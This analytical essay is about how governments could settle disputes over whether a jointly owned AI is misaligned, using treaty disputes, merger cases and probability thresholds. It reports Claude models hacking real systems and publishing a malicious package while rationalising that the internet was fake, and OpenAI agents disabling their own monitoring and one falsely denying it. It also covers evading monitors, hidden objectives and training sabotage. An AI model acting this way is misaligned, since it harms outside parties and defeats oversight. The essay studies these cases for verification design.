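| Dispute | Charge | Reply | Who judged | Did the accuser leave? | What is known now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | The Soviet Union was building a banned radar | Denial and counter-charges, then a confession | Nobody | No | True |
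| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant | Denial, then a visit in return for aid | American inspectors | No | Inspectors found empty tunnels |
| INF Treaty, American charge, 2014–19 | Russia had tested, and later deployed, a banned missile | Denial, counter-charges and a display | Nobody, though NATO backed the accuser | Yes | Very probably true |
| INF Treaty, Russian charge about launchers | American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles | Denial and a technical explanation | Nobody | It suspended the treaty after the United States did | Unresolved |
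| New START, 2023 | Russia had blocked inspections and meetings | Counter-charges and suspension | Nobody | No, but the accused suspended the treaty | The facts are agreed and the blame is not |
| Nuclear test ban, 2026 | China had tested a weapon in 2020 | Denial and a charge of pretext | Nobody, and monitors could not tell | No, but it has threatened to resume testing | Unresolved |

The six rows cover famous disputes, not a random sample, and the United States is the accuser in five of them. Disputes that diplomats settled quietly are missing because they never became famous. Any successful lies are missing too, since a lie that nobody exposed would look like a true or unresolved charge. A different selection would give a different picture. Including the Iran nuclear deal, for instance, would add an accuser that left even though inspectors had repeatedly reported compliance. The motives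 are also inferred from timing and public statements.

Whether a charge was true did not determine whether the accuser left. The Soviet radar plainly violated the ABM Treaty, but the United States stayed in it for years afterwards. The Russian missile very probably violated the INF Treaty, and the United States left that treaty at a time when it also wanted missiles of the same kind. An accuser's departure is therefore better evidence of what it wanted than of whether its charge was true.

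Denials were equally uninformative. The Soviet Union denied a true charge, and North Korea denied one that turned out to be false. Accused states made counter-charges nearly as often as they issued denials. If a party to a settlement responds to an alarm by denying everything and accusing the claimant of bad faith, the other parties should learn almost nothing from that response about whether the alarm is true.

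None of the six charges has been proven to be a fabrication that a government used to leave a treaty. The Chinese government says the test-ban charge is such a fabrication, but the evidence doesn't show that. This record offers little reassurance, because supreme-interests clauses usually let a government leave a treaty without inventing a violation. The cases therefore show little about what governments would do if an accusation were the only way out.

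The treaties' own commissions settled none of these disputes. Physical access helped, but only with some questions. Inspectors visiting Kumchang-ri could establish within days whether a reactor was there. Inspecting the 9M729 would have been less conclusive, because the dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which a parked missile doesn't show. Inspection is similarly inconclusive about whether an AI is misaligned. Inspectors can confirm that the joint successor is running on the agreed computers and still not know what it would do in a situation that nobody has tested.

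## What evidence of misalignment looks like and how it can be disputed

The range of Russia's 9M729 missile, which was in dispute, is something that can be measured, even though outsiders had no way to check it for years. An AI's aims can't be measured this way, so investigators have to infer them from what they can observe, and the same observations usually fit more than one aim. A joint successor that has run two countries' power grids faultlessly for ten years may be serving its owners, or it may be behaving well only until it no longer has to, as Consensus-1 does.

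The rule is also vaguer, because the INF Treaty gave the banned ranges in kilometres, whereas a settlement would have to describe the agreed aims in ordinary language. Two governments could therefore agree on everything the AI had done and still disagree about whether it was misaligned.

Investigators can study the system's behaviour in use, its test results, the reasoning it writes out as it works, its internal workings and its training records. A company investigation published in September 2026 used all five on a single set of incidents, so it is a good example of how much each kind of evidence can show.

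### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was investigating four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. In each case the model was taking a hacking test against a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had given it access.

In the incident that worried the company most, a model named Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security firm's live database. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target.

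In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it described the same behaviour as misaligned, saying the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

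These investigators owned the model, had all its logs and had no rival government to argue with, yet they still changed their interpretation within about six weeks. Two governments examining a joint successor should expect more difficulty interpreting the evidence.

### Behaviour in use

Logs are good evidence that something happened. For example, nobody disputes that Mythos 5 uploaded the package. A rival can check a log if both sides hold copies that neither could have altered. But the rival can usually still blame the action on the circumstances, which for Mythos 5 included a faulty test and an instruction to hack something.

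A separate incident weakens that excuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Logs are much worse at showing that nothing else happened. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, including those of the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million picked out by a preliminary scan, and found nothing else as serious. A system that worked for two countries would produce far more material, and a government that didn't trust the search could always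 claim that the worst incident was in the part nobody had read.

### Tests

A test can show how often a system misbehaves, and a rival with the same system and test can repeat it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

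A defender of the newer models could reasonably reply that the automated examiner running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models also took harmful actions only when their reasoning described the surroundings as fake, which was true. Good results are open to the opposite objection, that a model may behave better because it recognises a test. The company's own tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious.

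Investigators can learn more by changing one thing and running the model again. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 had just seen and restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model's reasoning acknowledged this in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

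This is better evidence than the original log. It counts against the excuse that the model didn't know, since learning more changed what it said but not what it did. It also counts against the theory that the model was determined to do harm, since one plain sentence was enough to stop the upload. Its weakness is that another Claude model had to invent the outside computers' replies in the longer reruns, which a rival could say made the behaviour unrepresentative.

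### Written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. Governments would probably quote this more than any other kind of evidence, because it most resembles a confession. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Someone accusing the model of misalignment would quote the first statement, and someone defending it would quote the second.

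Anthropic tested whether that confidence was justified. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the situation led it to a more convenient conclusion.

Questioning the model afterwards was of limited help. When the investigators described a question as private, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When they asked why it was carrying on despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Its answers contradicted one another, so some can't have been honest reports, and small changes in wording changed its replies. A government that wanted a confession from a joint successor could keep rephrasing the question until it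 got one. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions beforehand and publish all the answers.

Written reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that read it. One of the company's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers gave the monitor the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

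### Internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is representing from the numbers inside it. One tool used in the investigation turned those numbers into a paragraph of English. For 234 of Mythos 5's actions, its reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's paragraph contained a signal that the surroundings were real.

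Anthropic treats that result as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up. If the result were solid, it would be close to catching the model in a lie. Even accurate output can have an innocent meaning. The tool's description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may refer only to the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

A rival with the model and the tool could repeat this analysis, but it would also repeat any mistake the tool makes. Agreement between tools that the two sides had built separately would be stronger evidence. The company's researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience with them. Interpretability cannot yet settle such disputes conclusively.

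### The training record

The training record covers the data, rewards and decisions that produced a model. It is the best place to find out what caused a fault and whether somebody put it there. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's record and found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in 1.7% to 3.4% of training episodes but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward them directly.

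The company did find one decision that it now regrets, its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks that developers had made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, its safety results were only slightly worse, and the company released it. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy from midway through training and gave it more impossible tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, that copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

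Within one company, this looks like an ordinary product decision that went wrong, but it would look much worse in a laboratory run by two rival powers. Suppose engineers from one country had argued for dropping the exercises and the system later attacked something belonging to the other. The record would show who made the argument, but probably not whether they wanted a more pleasant product or a less reliable one.

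### The same facts, read several ways

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and one of them then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company thought the agents might have been harmlessly overpersistent but said it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also described the reason as unknown.

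Suppose copies of a joint successor had done the same thing. One government might say that the agents were overeager and had removed an obstacle to their work. Another might say that the system had acted to escape oversight. If most of the monitoring belonged to one country, that country might suspect that the system was secretly loyal to the other. The false denial wouldn't show which explanation was right, because an agent may deny an action to conceal it or because it has no accurate record of what it did.

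The readings predict different behavior, so investigators could test them. An overeager system should leave monitoring alone unless it interferes with the task. One trying to escape oversight might weaken monitoring regardless, and a disloyal one should treat the two countries' monitors differently. These experiments require time and copies of the system, and even good ones may leave people divided. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about what their evidence showed.

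### Blind audits of planted aims

Investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check their findings against, so researchers have trained models to have a hidden aim and asked other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, even when this made its answers worse for users. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

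Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three could study the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the data, applying interpretability techniques and writing prompts to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed to find the aim.

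The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams are too few to prove it, and the fourth may have differed in skill or luck. Separate teams also reached the same answer, which is encouraging because agreement between auditors who haven't spoken to each other is hard to dismiss as bias.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including a secret loyalty. The auditor was an AI agent with various tools. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It caught models that had learned the behaviour from written documents more easily than models that had learned it from examples, and extra training against confessing made the audits harder. Tools that worked well alone didn't always help the agent.

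Auditors can find a planted loyalty at least some of the time, which is encouraging for a settlement. But the researchers who designed these experiments knew that each model had something to find. An auditor of a joint successor wouldn't know that, so a failed search might mean either that the system was sound or that the fault was well hidden. The system would also be far more capable than the models tested.

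### The access that a claimant and a judge would need

Each kind of evidence requires something different from the people who find it and the people who check it.

| Evidence | What a claimant needs to find it | What a judge needs to check it | A likely defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour in use | Complete logs | Copies of the logs that neither side could have altered | The equipment was faulty or the instructions were unclear |
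| Test results | A copy of the system and freedom to design tests | The same version and the same test | The test provoked the behaviour |
| Written reasoning | The full reasoning, unedited | The same text, and a copy to question | The questions were leading |
| Internal workings | The numbers that make up the model, and tools to study them | The same numbers, and preferably different tools | The tool made it up |
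| Training record | The data, rewards and decisions of every team | Sealed originals and the computing power to repeat part of the training | Someone made an honest mistake |

A government that could use the joint successor but not examine it would be in the fourth team's position. It might notice odd behaviour but would struggle to show what caused it. Each party should therefore have full access from the first day, because it can't ask for more when making an accusation without revealing what it suspects.

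Researchers have studied how to check evidence for other AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when one country tests another's model. The testers must know that they have the right model, neither side should be able to steal secrets through the test, and the test has to measure something useful. Secure areas within AI chips could help with the first two by running only code that both sides have approved and keeping the data hidden, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even if engineers solve these problems, the third difficulty remains because the science of testing AI is at an early stage.

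Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly optimistic that states could eventually confirm which models, data and code a data centre has used. They describe six largely separate ways to do this, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies involved don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attack. The paper also distinguishes whether a model meets a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. A judge might be certain that they have the right copy of the joint successor and the right test result, and still not know whether the result amounts to misalignment.

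Much of the difficulty in these proposals comes from countries hiding their models from each other. Joint ownership would make this part easier because the parties to a settlement would share one model. But the logs would still contain each country's secrets. A record of everything the AI did for a country's army or tax office would be very valuable to a rival, which could claim the AI was misaligned in order to obtain it.

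### When the examined party controls disclosure

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has faced a version of this conflict. In 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That is a simpler question than what an AI's aims are, and METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from the company.

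METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Outsiders could check little of this. The report explains that Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

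Readers could have learned even less if METR had not secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and had not published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why the missing material matters. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that it "seems plausible" that the speed-up was more than twofold. Neither statement is a lie, but the public version would leave a reader more confident. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed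 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine internal models for a joint report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control. However, METR has said, about another review, that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them, and a government accused of planting a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to do so.

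The company's reason for redacting is legitimate, but a party to a settlement would give the same reason for hiding a private breakthrough. If the country that hosts the joint successor may withhold anything useful to a competitor, it can withhold almost anything about the system. The parties could allow redactions in the public version but not in the judge's. The judge should also be free to say which conclusions rest on secret material, since that right preserved much of the value of METR's assessment.

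### How a sound shared AI can appear to change sides

The disputes described so far are hard to settle because the evidence is weak. But two governments could sincerely disagree even with excellent evidence, because a joint AI can come to favour one owner while working exactly as agreed. Critch and Russell explain the mathematical reason for this using an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob are about to share a cake they haven't seen. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. A robot will divide it. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 90% of 30, which is 27, so both prefer the second arrangement.

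The second arrangement is a bet, and a robot that always gives Alice's and Bob's interests the same fixed weights can't carry it out. Critch and Russell prove a general version of this. If owners have different beliefs, a shared agent that is efficient, or Pareto optimal, must give more weight over time to the owner whose predictions fit what it observes. An owner's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it had given to what actually happened. For owners A and B, with old weights w and with probabilities P for the event that occurred,

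new weight of A = (w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>) / (w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose two countries start with equal weights. Country A thinks a severe drought in the next decade is 90% likely, and country B thinks it is 30% likely. The drought comes. A's share is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the new weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 75% and 25%. If a second event then happened that A had also thought 90% likely and B 30% likely, the weights would become 90% and 10%.

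Both governments could have signed this arrangement gladly. If the drought had not come, B would have had 87.5% of the weight. A therefore expected a weight of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 69%, and B expected 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 87.5, also about 69%. Each expected to get more than half the weight, though one of them was certain to get less.

Ten years later, B's ministers may never have read the original forecasts. They see the AI increasingly side with A when the two countries' interests conflict. B's engineers design a test, find a strong bias and hand the test to A's engineers, who get the same result. All the evidence is sound, but the AI is doing what both countries asked for, and B sincerely but mistakenly believes that A has planted a secret loyalty.

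Investigators could tell the two apart if the countries wrote down their forecasts at the start. They could calculate what the weights should be by now and compare them with the AI's behaviour. They could also give a copy of the AI a made-up history in which B's forecasts had come true. An efficient AI would then lean toward B, while one with a secret loyalty to A would probably keep favouring A.

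The theorem assumes that both owners know exactly what policy the agent will follow and what the other believed at the outset. In practice, a trained system wouldn't contain a pair of weights that anyone could look up, and governments don't assign a probability to every event. The parties might do better to require fixed weights and give up some efficiency, as Alice and Bob would if they accepted 20 each instead of 27. Any lasting drift toward one country would then be a reason for suspicion, and the government that lost out would not be asked to accept a mathematical argument that the drift was fair.

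### Faults that the accuser caused

A party that helps to train the joint successor could cause the fault it later reports. This would be more dangerous than forging a log, because the AI really would be misaligned and tests would confirm it.

Training a model on one narrow task might be enough to cause such a fault. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving harmful advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. The most affected model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of ordinary questions.

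In a similar study from 2026, Anthropic researchers built a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, in which completing the task required attacking an outside organisation. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs.

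These experiments make sabotage plausible, because a small, specialised change in training can have wide effects that don't resemble it. They also make accidents plausible, because a harmful dataset can differ from a harmless one only in its context. When Betley and colleagues changed the task so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. An investigator who finds bad data from the claimant's engineers has found a likely cause, but still has to establish whether they added it deliberately.

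The parties could make sabotage much harder to hide by keeping sealed records. Whenever a team adds data or changes the training, each party would store a copy, and they would exchange a short digital fingerprint of it. If anyone altered a copy later, its fingerprint would no longer match. The record would show which team had contributed what, and interviews with the engineers might show why. Baker and colleagues caution that evidence from staff depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are, so a small group of loyal saboteurs might keep quiet.

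The parties should also keep agreed reference copies of the joint successor from each stage of its development. When a party reports a fault, investigators would check these as well as the copy the claimant has been using. If the claimant's copy has the fault and the matching reference copy doesn't, the claimant's copy most likely changed while the claimant had it. If the fault first appears in the twelfth reference copy, investigators can concentrate on what changed between the eleventh and twelfth. They could then repeat that part of the training without the suspect data, much as Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a copy saved midway through training to see what the missing exercises would have done.

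Both sides would have to run the decisive tests themselves or watch them run on computers they had secured together. Scher and Thiergart say a data centre that all parties trust for this purpose would be hard to build. Building it before a dispute would at least be easier than building it during one. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to make a partial rerun look honest.

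None of this would catch a fault that somebody planted before the first reference copy was made, so the sealing has to begin on the first day of training. The reference copies are also dangerous, because each is a working version of perhaps the most powerful AI in the world. A government that took one could restart its own programme in days. The parties would have to store the copies so that neither could run one alone.

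## How strong the evidence must be for each step

Even with sealed records and jointly run tests, investigators would usually end up with a probability that the joint successor is misaligned, not proof either way. The parties would then have to decide what to do at, say, 15%. The right response depends on how much they would lose by it if the alarm were false and how much harm it would prevent if the alarm were true. But they first need to know how strong a piece of evidence an alarm is when some governments raise one only to leave the agreement.

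### How opportunists devalue every alarm

Suppose that before anyone complains, there is a 5% chance that the joint successor is misaligned. If it is misaligned, there is an 80% chance that some party notices and raises an alarm. If it is aligned, honest mistakes still produce an alarm 5% of the time.

Now imagine 10,000 settlements like this one. The system is misaligned in 500 of them, and 400 of those produce an alarm. It is sound in the other 9,500, and 475 of those produce an alarm too. That makes 875 alarms, of which 400 are true, or 46%. In one line,

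(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 46%.

Suppose next that some governments start using alarms to get out of the agreement, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 25%. There are still 400 true alarms, but there are now 2,375 false ones:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.04 / 0.2775 ≈ 14%.

An honest government's alarm now carries less than a third of the weight.

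This calculation treats an alarm as an accusation without supporting evidence, but the parties can learn more by testing the system. Suppose a test flags 70% of misaligned systems and 10% of sound ones. If the parties run it after each of the 2,775 alarms, it flags 280 misaligned systems and about 238 sound ones, so a flagged system has a 54% chance of being misaligned. A system that passes has a 5% chance, roughly the same as before the alarm. A decent test can therefore restore most of the information that alarms lost because of opportunists' false claims, provided that the parties are willing to run it when an alarm implies only a 14% chance of misalignment.

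### The threshold for acting

Let C be the cost of taking a step when the system is sound, and B the harm that the step averts when the system is misaligned, after subtracting the step's own cost. If the probability of misalignment is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The step is worth taking when the benefit is larger, which works out as

p > C / (C + B).

If B is 300, a short pause with a loss of 5 is justified when the probability that the shared AI is misaligned is above 5/305, or 1.6%. Letting the parties restart their own AI, with a loss of 100, is justified only above 100/400, or 25%. At 14%, the parties should pause the shared AI but not restart their own.

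Applying one standard to both steps would be a mistake. If the parties required a 25% chance of misalignment for both, they would keep running a system with a one-in-seven chance of being misaligned. With a threshold of only 1.6%, nearly every alarm would restart the race.

The 1.6% threshold assumes that pausing a misaligned system averts all the harm it would do. The chance of misalignment was already 5% before anyone raised an alarm, so the formula would seem to recommend pausing immediately, and again whenever the system resumed. But a month's pause averts only a month's harm unless investigators use the time to find the fault. If they have nothing to investigate and B, the harm averted, is just 3, the threshold is 5/8, or 63%. If the pause lets them run the 70% test, B is about 210 and the threshold is 2.3%. Investigators therefore need a lead to follow up during the pause, and an alarm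 backed by specific evidence gives them one.

### A ladder of steps

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors whose findings about a country's AI are ambiguous could first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious facility or staff more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the country turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation, which might have a high economic cost.

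That list is for a country suspected of breaking the rules. Under a settlement, suspicion falls mainly on the shared system, so the upper steps have to cover what will replace it. The costs below are invented, like the others, and B is 300 throughout.

| Step | What happens | Cost if the system is sound | Worth taking above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inquiry | Investigators examine the logs and test copies of the system | 1 | 0.3% |
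| Short pause | The system stops some or all of its work while they test it | 5 | 1.6% |
| Replacement | The parties retire the system and jointly run an older copy or a new one | 60 | 17% |
| Release | The parties shut the system down, and each may restart its own AI | 100 | 25% |

These thresholds compare each step with doing nothing, but the parties also have to compare the steps with one another. If a replacement would avert 270 of the 300, release would avert only 30 more, and it would do 40 more harm if the system turned out to be sound. Release is then better than a replacement only if the probability that the system is misaligned is above 40/70, or about 57%.

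In the running example, the alarm puts the probability of misalignment at 14%, which leads to an inquiry and a pause. If the system then fails the test, the probability rises to 54%, which justifies a replacement but not quite a release. If it passes, the parties turn it back on.

Governments would be released from the agreement sooner if replacing the AI couldn't solve the problem. The fault might go back to the earliest saved copy, or one government might have planted it, and the others would then hardly want to build the next system with that government.

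The harm from a pause also depends on preparation. If hospitals and power grids couldn't cope without the joint successor, even a short pause might do 50 units of harm, and the threshold for pausing would rise to 14%. The parties could keep both low by maintaining simpler backup systems and pausing the most dangerous uses first, such as anything connected to weapons.

### Two buyers who wanted to leave

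Courts face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a company may back out of a merger. Merger agreements often let a buyer refuse to complete the purchase if the target has suffered a "material adverse effect", which is roughly a serious and lasting decline in its business. A buyer that has simply changed its mind can allege that such a decline has occurred.

Tyson Foods, the leading American chicken distributor, agreed on 1 January 2001 to buy IBP, the leading beef distributor, for $30 a share. Tyson had raised its bid by $4 a share after learning of an accounting fraud at a small IBP subsidiary and other problems. Then a severe winter hurt both companies. In late March Tyson's founder and controlling shareholder, Don Tyson, decided to pull out, and the lawyers then wrote a letter giving reasons. The letter complained about IBP's financial statements but didn't allege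 a material adverse effect, which Tyson argued only later.

The judge in *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, Strine (2001), concluded that Tyson was suffering from buyer's regret. He still had to decide whether IBP had declined badly enough to excuse Tyson from the merger. IBP's first-quarter operating earnings were 64% lower than a year before, but analysts expected a recovery, and Tyson's own bank still considered $30 a share a fair price. Strine wrote that he was "confessedly torn". He held that a buyer must make a strong showing, found that Tyson hadn't, and ordered it to complete the merger.

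The other buyer was Fresenius, a German healthcare company, which agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn's business collapsed in the next quarter. That autumn Fresenius received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn was breaking the rules on drug development and quality. Fresenius passed the letters to Akorn and investigated. It found pervasive problems with the reliability of Akorn's data, which by Akorn's own estimate would take three years to fix. Akorn's head of quality had also submitted fraudulent data to the US Food and Drug Administration. Fresenius offered Akorn more time, Akorn declined, and Fresenius ended the agreement in April 2018.

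In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), Akorn accused Fresenius of having buyer's remorse and manufacturing a case for leaving their merger agreement. The judge found some evidence for this. He believed that by mid-November 2017 Fresenius's senior executives no longer wanted the merger on the agreed terms. But he ruled for Fresenius because its investigation had "uncovered real problems" and its remorse was justified.

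This was the first time a buyer had won such a case after a trial under Delaware law, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn* (Micheletti and Atkins, 2018). Laster cites a legal scholar's suggestion that earlier buyers may have failed partly because judges suspected them of using the clause as a pretext. If so, past opportunists made it harder for later buyers to be believed, which is a real court example of the fall from 46% to 14%. The earlier buyers may also just have had weak cases.

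Both judges had to choose between letting the buyer go and holding it to the deal. Strine could not order a six-month pause to see whether IBP's earnings recovered, which might have suited a judge who was torn. The parties to a settlement can allow for such a pause when they write the clause.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this close, the outcome can depend on who has to prove the claim and how strong the proof must be. Strine explained in a footnote that, on the same facts, IBP would have lost if the law had required it to disprove a material adverse effect by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

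In the Akorn case, Laster required more proof for the more drastic order. Fresenius had to show that its grounds for leaving were more likely than not to be true, but Akorn needed clear and convincing evidence to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

It seems right that a government seeking release from a settlement must prove that the shared AI is misaligned, because its release could harm everyone else. Requiring proof works badly for the lower steps, because a government that has noticed a few strange log entries can't prove much until somebody investigates, and the evidence may be on another country's computers.

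Under the opposite rule, once a government raised a credible alarm, those who wanted to keep the system would have to prove it was aligned. They would always lose, because nobody can currently prove that about an advanced AI. In this example, even a system that no one had accused and that had passed the 70% test would have a 1.7% chance of being misaligned, so a rule that required 99% confidence would shut it down. A liar could therefore get the system shut down with any false allegation that counted as credible.

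A narrower duty to produce records and explain them could reasonably shift to whoever holds the records. Under the FDA's rules, as Laster describes them, a drug company must prove where its data came from and that the data are what the company says they are. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

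A fallback clause could combine these ideas. An alarm would count as credible if it described specific behaviour that others could check for, such as a falsified log on a given date. Any party with relevant logs, copies or engineers would then have to make them available and explain the behaviour if it could. If it refused, the judge could assume that the missing material supported the other side. The claimant would have the same duty, and would still have to prove misalignment before anyone was released from the agreement. The judge shouldn't hold missing logs against a government that never had them, since a misaligned system might delete its own records.

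The clause also has to say who must justify ending a pause. If the system stays off until someone proves it aligned, it will stay off forever. A more workable rule would require the parties that want it turned back on to complete the agreed tests and either explain the reported behaviour or repair its cause. The pause should have a fixed end date, which the judge could extend if a test failed or a party was holding something back.

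### Whether motive should matter once the facts are proved

Laster's ruling suggests that the claimant's motive should not matter. If investigators have reproduced a dangerous fault on their own copies, the system is equally dangerous whether the government that reported it was frightened or scheming. A suspicious motive is a reason to check the evidence more closely, but once others have confirmed the fault themselves, they don't have to rely on the claimant's word.

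Investigating motives is also slow and often impossible. The Akorn trial drew on 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions, and Laster still found evidence on both sides. In a 2026 case, the chief executive of the games company Krafton had asked a chatbot how to avoid paying up to $250 million more for a studio the company had bought. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger report in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the court used the chat logs to establish that Krafton's reasons for dismissing the studio's managers were a pretext. The executive admitted deleting some of the logs. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but nobody is likely to get a nuclear power's cabinet papers.

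The argument for considering motive is that if a true fault always brings full release, governments have a reason to save up faults for a convenient moment. A government might find a defect in March, say nothing while the joint successor is useful to it, and report the defect in October when its own replacement is ready. Everyone else would have run the risk for seven months. IBP argued that leaving on a pretext itself breached the duty of good faith, but Strine didn't need to decide the point.

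A claimant may also have caused the fault it reports. Delaware's courts hold parties to a contract responsible for this. In August 2026, a judge ruled that a buyer couldn't end a merger agreement over a missed deadline because the buyer's own actions were the "primary cause" of the regulatory delay, according to *Del. Chancery Finds Buyer's Actions Caused HSR Second Request, Foreclosing Termination* (2026).

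Both answers can be right if they apply to different steps. The claimant's motive shouldn't affect whether the AI is paused, repaired or replaced, because those steps protect all the parties from a real fault. Motive could affect whether the claimant is released from the agreement, but even then the judge should look at conduct that leaves a record, such as failing to disclose a known defect or planting one. Wanting to leave should not by itself count against a government. Otherwise a new government that disliked the settlement and found a real defect in the archive would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

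Releasing a country from a settlement is more serious than releasing a buyer from a merger. Fresenius could escape Akorn's bad data by walking away, but a country that leaves a settlement can't count on being safe from the shared AI, and its departure might restart a race.

### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows how likely a future joint AI is to be misaligned or how many alarms about one would be false, so the numbers in this kind of calculation will always be guesses.

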